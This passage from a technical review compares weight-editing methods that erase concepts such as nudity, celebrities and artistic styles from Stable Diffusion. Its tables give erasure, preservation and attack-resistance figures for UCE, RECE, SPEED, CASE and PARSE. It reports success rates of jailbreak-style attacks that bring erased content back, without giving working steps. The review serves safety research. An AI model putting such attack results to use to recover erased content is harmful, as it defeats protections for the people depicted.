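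Putting $p$ on the preserve list reduces this ratio but rarely makes it zero. Double Projections makes it zero by allowing no change to the preserved outputs. The method's other projection sets the destination to the part of $c$ that lies within the span of some safe concepts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8 percent of images after Double Projections and 7.8 percent after UCE, averaged over ten classes. Most of that difference came from golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 56 percent of images after UCE and in none after Double Projections. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 points with Double Projections and 6.7 with UCE. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same single destination for each object, such as "temple" for "church", so the gain came from Double Projections' restriction on the weights and its better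 handling of multi-word names.

The other classes still changed a little, even though the edit leaves their listed embeddings alone. A word's embedding depends on its position in the prompt and on the words around it, so the embedding that reaches the U-Net is rarely the one on the list. This also limits erasure, because a single embedding of "church" doesn't cover all the embeddings that can produce a church. Zhang and colleagues did not run attacks to see how many still work after the edit.

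A strict rule against changing preserved outputs allows fewer edits as the list of preserved concepts grows, and it permits no change once those concepts span all 768 dimensions of the text embeddings. The closed-form method SPEED shortens the list by computing an edit with nothing preserved, measuring how far each candidate's output moves, and keeping only the candidates that move more than average. It then adds copies of those embeddings, altered slightly and only in directions that the weight matrix hardly responds to. Finally, it fixes the outputs for the start-of-text marker and the empty prompt exactly. Fixing the empty prompt's output would also keep the target output from drifting, which can spoil later rounds of RECE.

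*SPEED* tests UCE and RECE under the same conditions. The table shows the results of erasing multiple celebrities at once. The recognition rates come from a celebrity detector, and the unedited model's CLIP score on everyday captions was 26.53.

| Celebrities erased | Method | Erased people recognised (%) | Other people recognised (%) | CLIP score on everyday captions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
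| 10 | UCE | 0.2 | 71.2 | 24.07 | 1.5 |
| | RECE | 0.3 | 67.4 | 16.75 | 2.5 |
| | SPEED | 1.8 | 89.1 | 26.47 | 3.8 |
| 100 | UCE | 0.0 | 20.9 | 13.49 | 2.1 |
| | RECE | 2.4 | 23.7 | 12.09 | 11.0 |
| | SPEED | 5.9 | 85.5 | 26.22 | 5.0 |

Only SPEED left the model usable after erasing 100 celebrities, while UCE and RECE badly damaged it. UCE erased them all in a single solve, so erasing everything at once is not safe by itself. Gandikota and colleagues got much better results when they erased 100 artists together, with 900 other artists on the preserve list.

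SPEED also compares well with RECE when erasing a single style. After each method had erased Van Gogh, the CLIP scores for Van Gogh prompts were almost the same, at 26.3 for SPEED and 26.4 for RECE, against 28.8 for the unedited model. But SPEED changed Monet images much less, with an FID of 16.9 relative to the originals, against 61.1 for RECE. For the cartoon character Snoopy, RECE lowered the CLIP score much further, to 18.4 against 23.5 for SPEED. The SPEED paper treats RECE's lower score as over-erasure.

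Better protection of other concepts does not make the erasure harder to undo. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than RECE, tested attacks on a model from which SPEED had erased nudity. Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity 16 percent of the time and a search over embeddings did so 52 percent, compared with about 90 percent for each on the unedited model. Three of the four other methods that *GRACE* compared with its own did worse than SPEED against the embedding search.

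*HOSE* (2026) continues this approach by confining the weight change to directions orthogonal to general knowledge and limiting the change in each layer separately. Sun and colleagues blame adding any update to the weights. In their analysis, a neuron's direction matters more for concepts than its magnitude, and the model's general ability depends on the angles between neurons.

### Single edits that describe the concept more fully

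*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) widens the description of the concept by embedding several prompts about it. It finds the main directions these embeddings share using singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data they explain. A weighting function sets how strongly to remove each direction. The edit then projects the weighted directions out of the key and value matrices while protecting a second set of directions built from concepts to keep.

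Moon and colleagues object that these methods all still work on text embeddings. They instead represent a concept by the outputs of the cross-attention layers while the model generates an image of it. They called their method PURE in an earlier version of their paper, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, and CASE (Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure) in the later version.

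CASE takes six short phrasings of the target and generates from each, with 10 different noise seeds and 10 denoising steps. At every step it records the output of each cross-attention layer, averaged over the picture. For each layer it then finds the directions that account for 95 percent of the variation in these recordings, and does the same for the concepts to keep. If $P_F$ projects onto the target's directions and $P_R$ onto the protected ones, the layer's edit is

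$$W\leftarrow EW^{\text{old}},\qquad E=I-P_F(I-P_R).$$

$E$ is the closest matrix to one that deletes the target's directions, among those that leave the protected directions unchanged. The recordings take 6,000 denoising steps with nine concepts to keep, about as many as generating 120 ordinary images.

The reasoning fits the value matrices well. A layer's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so if the attention weights stay the same, multiplying the values by $E$ also multiplies the output by $E$. But Moon and colleagues apply the same $E$ to the key matrices, and a direction in value space has no particular meaning in key space. Their ablations don't include an edit to the values alone.

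The choice of representation made a large difference. Activations kept their fivefold lead in the classifier test even when both versions were built from only six vectors. When Moon and colleagues ran the complete erasure with text embeddings instead of activations, the target appeared in 39.2 percent of images, up from 13.9 percent, while neighbouring concepts survived about equally well. Recording only a single denoising step left the target in 74.1 percent of images.

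They also tested whether more prompts could improve the text-based edit, erasing Pikachu with between 6 and 50 natural prompts. The extra prompts made that edit stronger but damaged other characters more. The activation-based edit was already strong with a few prompts, and other characters were better preserved as the number grew. A fuller description of the concept therefore seems to help most when it is built from activations rather than text.

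Moon and colleagues also tested UCE and CURE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with these results for nudity.

| Measure (%) | Unedited | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity on ordinary prompts | 37.7 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 1.6 |
| Nudity with Ring-A-Bell prompts | 73.1 | 42.7 | 59.2 | 2.7 |
| Nudity after the UnlearnDiff attack | not reported | 99.2 | 98.3 | 34.7 |
| Nudity after the CCE attack | not reported | 51.4 | 32.4 | 23.2 |
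| Nearby concepts preserved | 60.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 40.2 |

CASE resisted every attack better than the other two edits, but it harmed nearby concepts much more. For nudity, Moon and colleagues used 50 I2P prompts instead of six phrasings, and they protected no other concepts, which probably explains both the stronger resistance and the greater harm. CURE clearly beat UCE only against the CCE attack, and its lead against UnlearnDiff was under one point, so describing a concept by several text embeddings was not reliably better than using its name.

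UCE erased celebrities more thoroughly than CASE, leaving them recognisable in 0.2 percent of images compared with 10.2 percent, but CASE preserved other celebrities better. For artistic styles, CASE was better at both erasing and preserving. It left the erased style in 20.7 percent of images, compared with 37.2 percent for UCE, and a detector found other artists' styles in 60.1 percent of the images meant to show them, compared with 14.0 percent for UCE.

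### How PARSE combines a wide start with repeated search

PARSE, the method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, begins with a wide description of the concept and then searches for whatever that description missed. It needs a record of how each token in the text encoder's vocabulary steers image generation. To build a record, it prompts the model with a phrase such as "a photo of [token]" and takes the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. It summarises this difference at each U-Net layer and averages over 3 random seeds and 50 denoising steps. It also stores a few pictures for each token.

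1. Rank all tokens by how closely their steering records match the target's, and take the best matches (1,000 by default).
2. Check the stored pictures with CLIP and keep only the tokens whose pictures consistently show the target. When the target is "apple", this drops "fruit". The tokens that remain form the erase list, and the rest of the vocabulary, about 40,000 tokens, forms the keep list.
3. Convert both lists into value vectors. Subtract from the erase vectors anything that the keep vectors can account for, and turn what is left into a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{E}$.
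4. Delete those directions from the original model's value vectors by multiplying them by $P=I-\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^{\top}$. The keys stay as they were.
5. Search the edited model for a trigger with 1,000 steps of textual inversion on example pictures of the concept.
6. Convert the trigger to a value vector of length 1 and remove the parts that lie within the erased or protected directions. If the remainder is longer than 0.6, add its direction to $\mathcal{E}$ and return to step 4. Otherwise stop, and stop in any case after five rounds.

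Step 3 can't use the full keep list. Value vectors come from 768-dimensional embeddings, so the span of 40,000 of them would almost certainly contain the erase vectors, leaving nothing to delete. An implementation has to use only the strongest directions of the keep list, which brings back the trade-off SPEED addresses between protecting other concepts and leaving enough directions free to edit.

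The threshold of 0.6 means that at least 36 percent of the trigger's squared length must lie outside both the erased and the protected directions. The edited model has already deleted the erased directions from its value vectors, so in practice the check measures how much of the trigger lies outside the protected ones. By design, PARSE therefore skips a trigger that works mostly through protected directions, even if it brings the concept back. In the paper's tests, the learned-embedding attack CCE succeeded between 3.4 and 3.5 percent of the time at thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the exact setting hardly mattered.

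PARSE's rounds should also be safer than RECE's because PARSE keeps a record of deleted directions and applies every new projection to the original weights, so edits don't compound.

### What the repeated search adds

The paper's ablation switches PARSE's components on and off. The table shows how often CCE brought each concept back. The projection that protects the keep list was active in every row.

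| Vocabulary search | Repeated search | Nudity (%) | Van Gogh's style (%) | Garbage truck (%) | FID after erasing nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 88 | 64 | 95 | 15.20 |
| No | Yes | 64 | 40 | 58 | 15.35 |
| Yes | No | 24 | 10 | 13 | 14.70 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.4 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 14.24 |

Used alone, the wide vocabulary search cut CCE's success rate on nudity by 64 points, while repeated search cut it by 24. The gap was even larger for garbage trucks. Adding repeated search after the wide search still helped with nudity, lowering the rate from 24 to 3.4 percent, but it lowered the rate by only about 4 points for the style and the object.

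The extra rounds of search appear to have done no measurable harm to ordinary images. Adding them lowered FID for nudity and raised it by 0.04 or less for the other two concepts. The drop may well be noise, since it is hard to see why deleting extra directions would improve ordinary images. Most figures in the three intermediate rows are whole numbers, while results elsewhere in the paper have two decimals, so small differences in those rows mean little.

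PARSE has an advantage in this test because its search, like CCE, works by textual inversion. The pattern was the same with UnlearnDiff, which searches for prompts instead. Adding repeated search to the wide start lowered UnlearnDiff's success from 27 to 5.4 percent on nudity and to zero on the other two concepts.

The complete PARSE method resisted every attack in the paper better than RECE did. On nudity, the CCE attack succeeded 3.4 percent of the time against PARSE and 46.8 percent against RECE. STEREO, which looks for weaknesses and then strengthens the erasure to cover them, came close to PARSE on nudity (5.4 percent) and garbage trucks (9.8 percent). However, it degraded everyday images more, with an FID above 16 for all three concepts, while PARSE stayed within 0.2 of the unedited model's 14.23.

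These results do not show that RECE's own search would add as much to a wide initial edit. PARSE's search is stronger, and the paper did not test RECE's formula in its place. PARSE takes 10.7 minutes per concept on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, while RECE takes 3.4 seconds on a much slower consumer card. Building the vocabulary records also takes 4.9 hours on several H100s, though a developer has to do this only once for each base model. Textual inversion also needs example pictures, which a developer may not want to hold for some kinds of unsafe content.

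The authors acknowledge that an index of single tokens may describe multi-word or context-dependent concepts poorly. CASE avoids that problem by recording whole prompts, but no test compares the two approaches. PARSE's experiments leave out Double Projections, CURE, SPEED and CASE, and Moon and colleagues' experiments leave out RECE and PARSE.

Both papers test UCE, but their results for it differ too much to support comparing other methods across the papers. After UCE had erased nudity, UnlearnDiff succeeded 99.2 percent of the time in Moon and colleagues' test and 70.9 percent in PARSE's. CCE succeeded more often in PARSE's test, at 71.2 percent compared with 51.4 percent. CCE's success rates of 3.4 percent against PARSE and 23.2 percent against CASE therefore don't establish which method is harder to attack.
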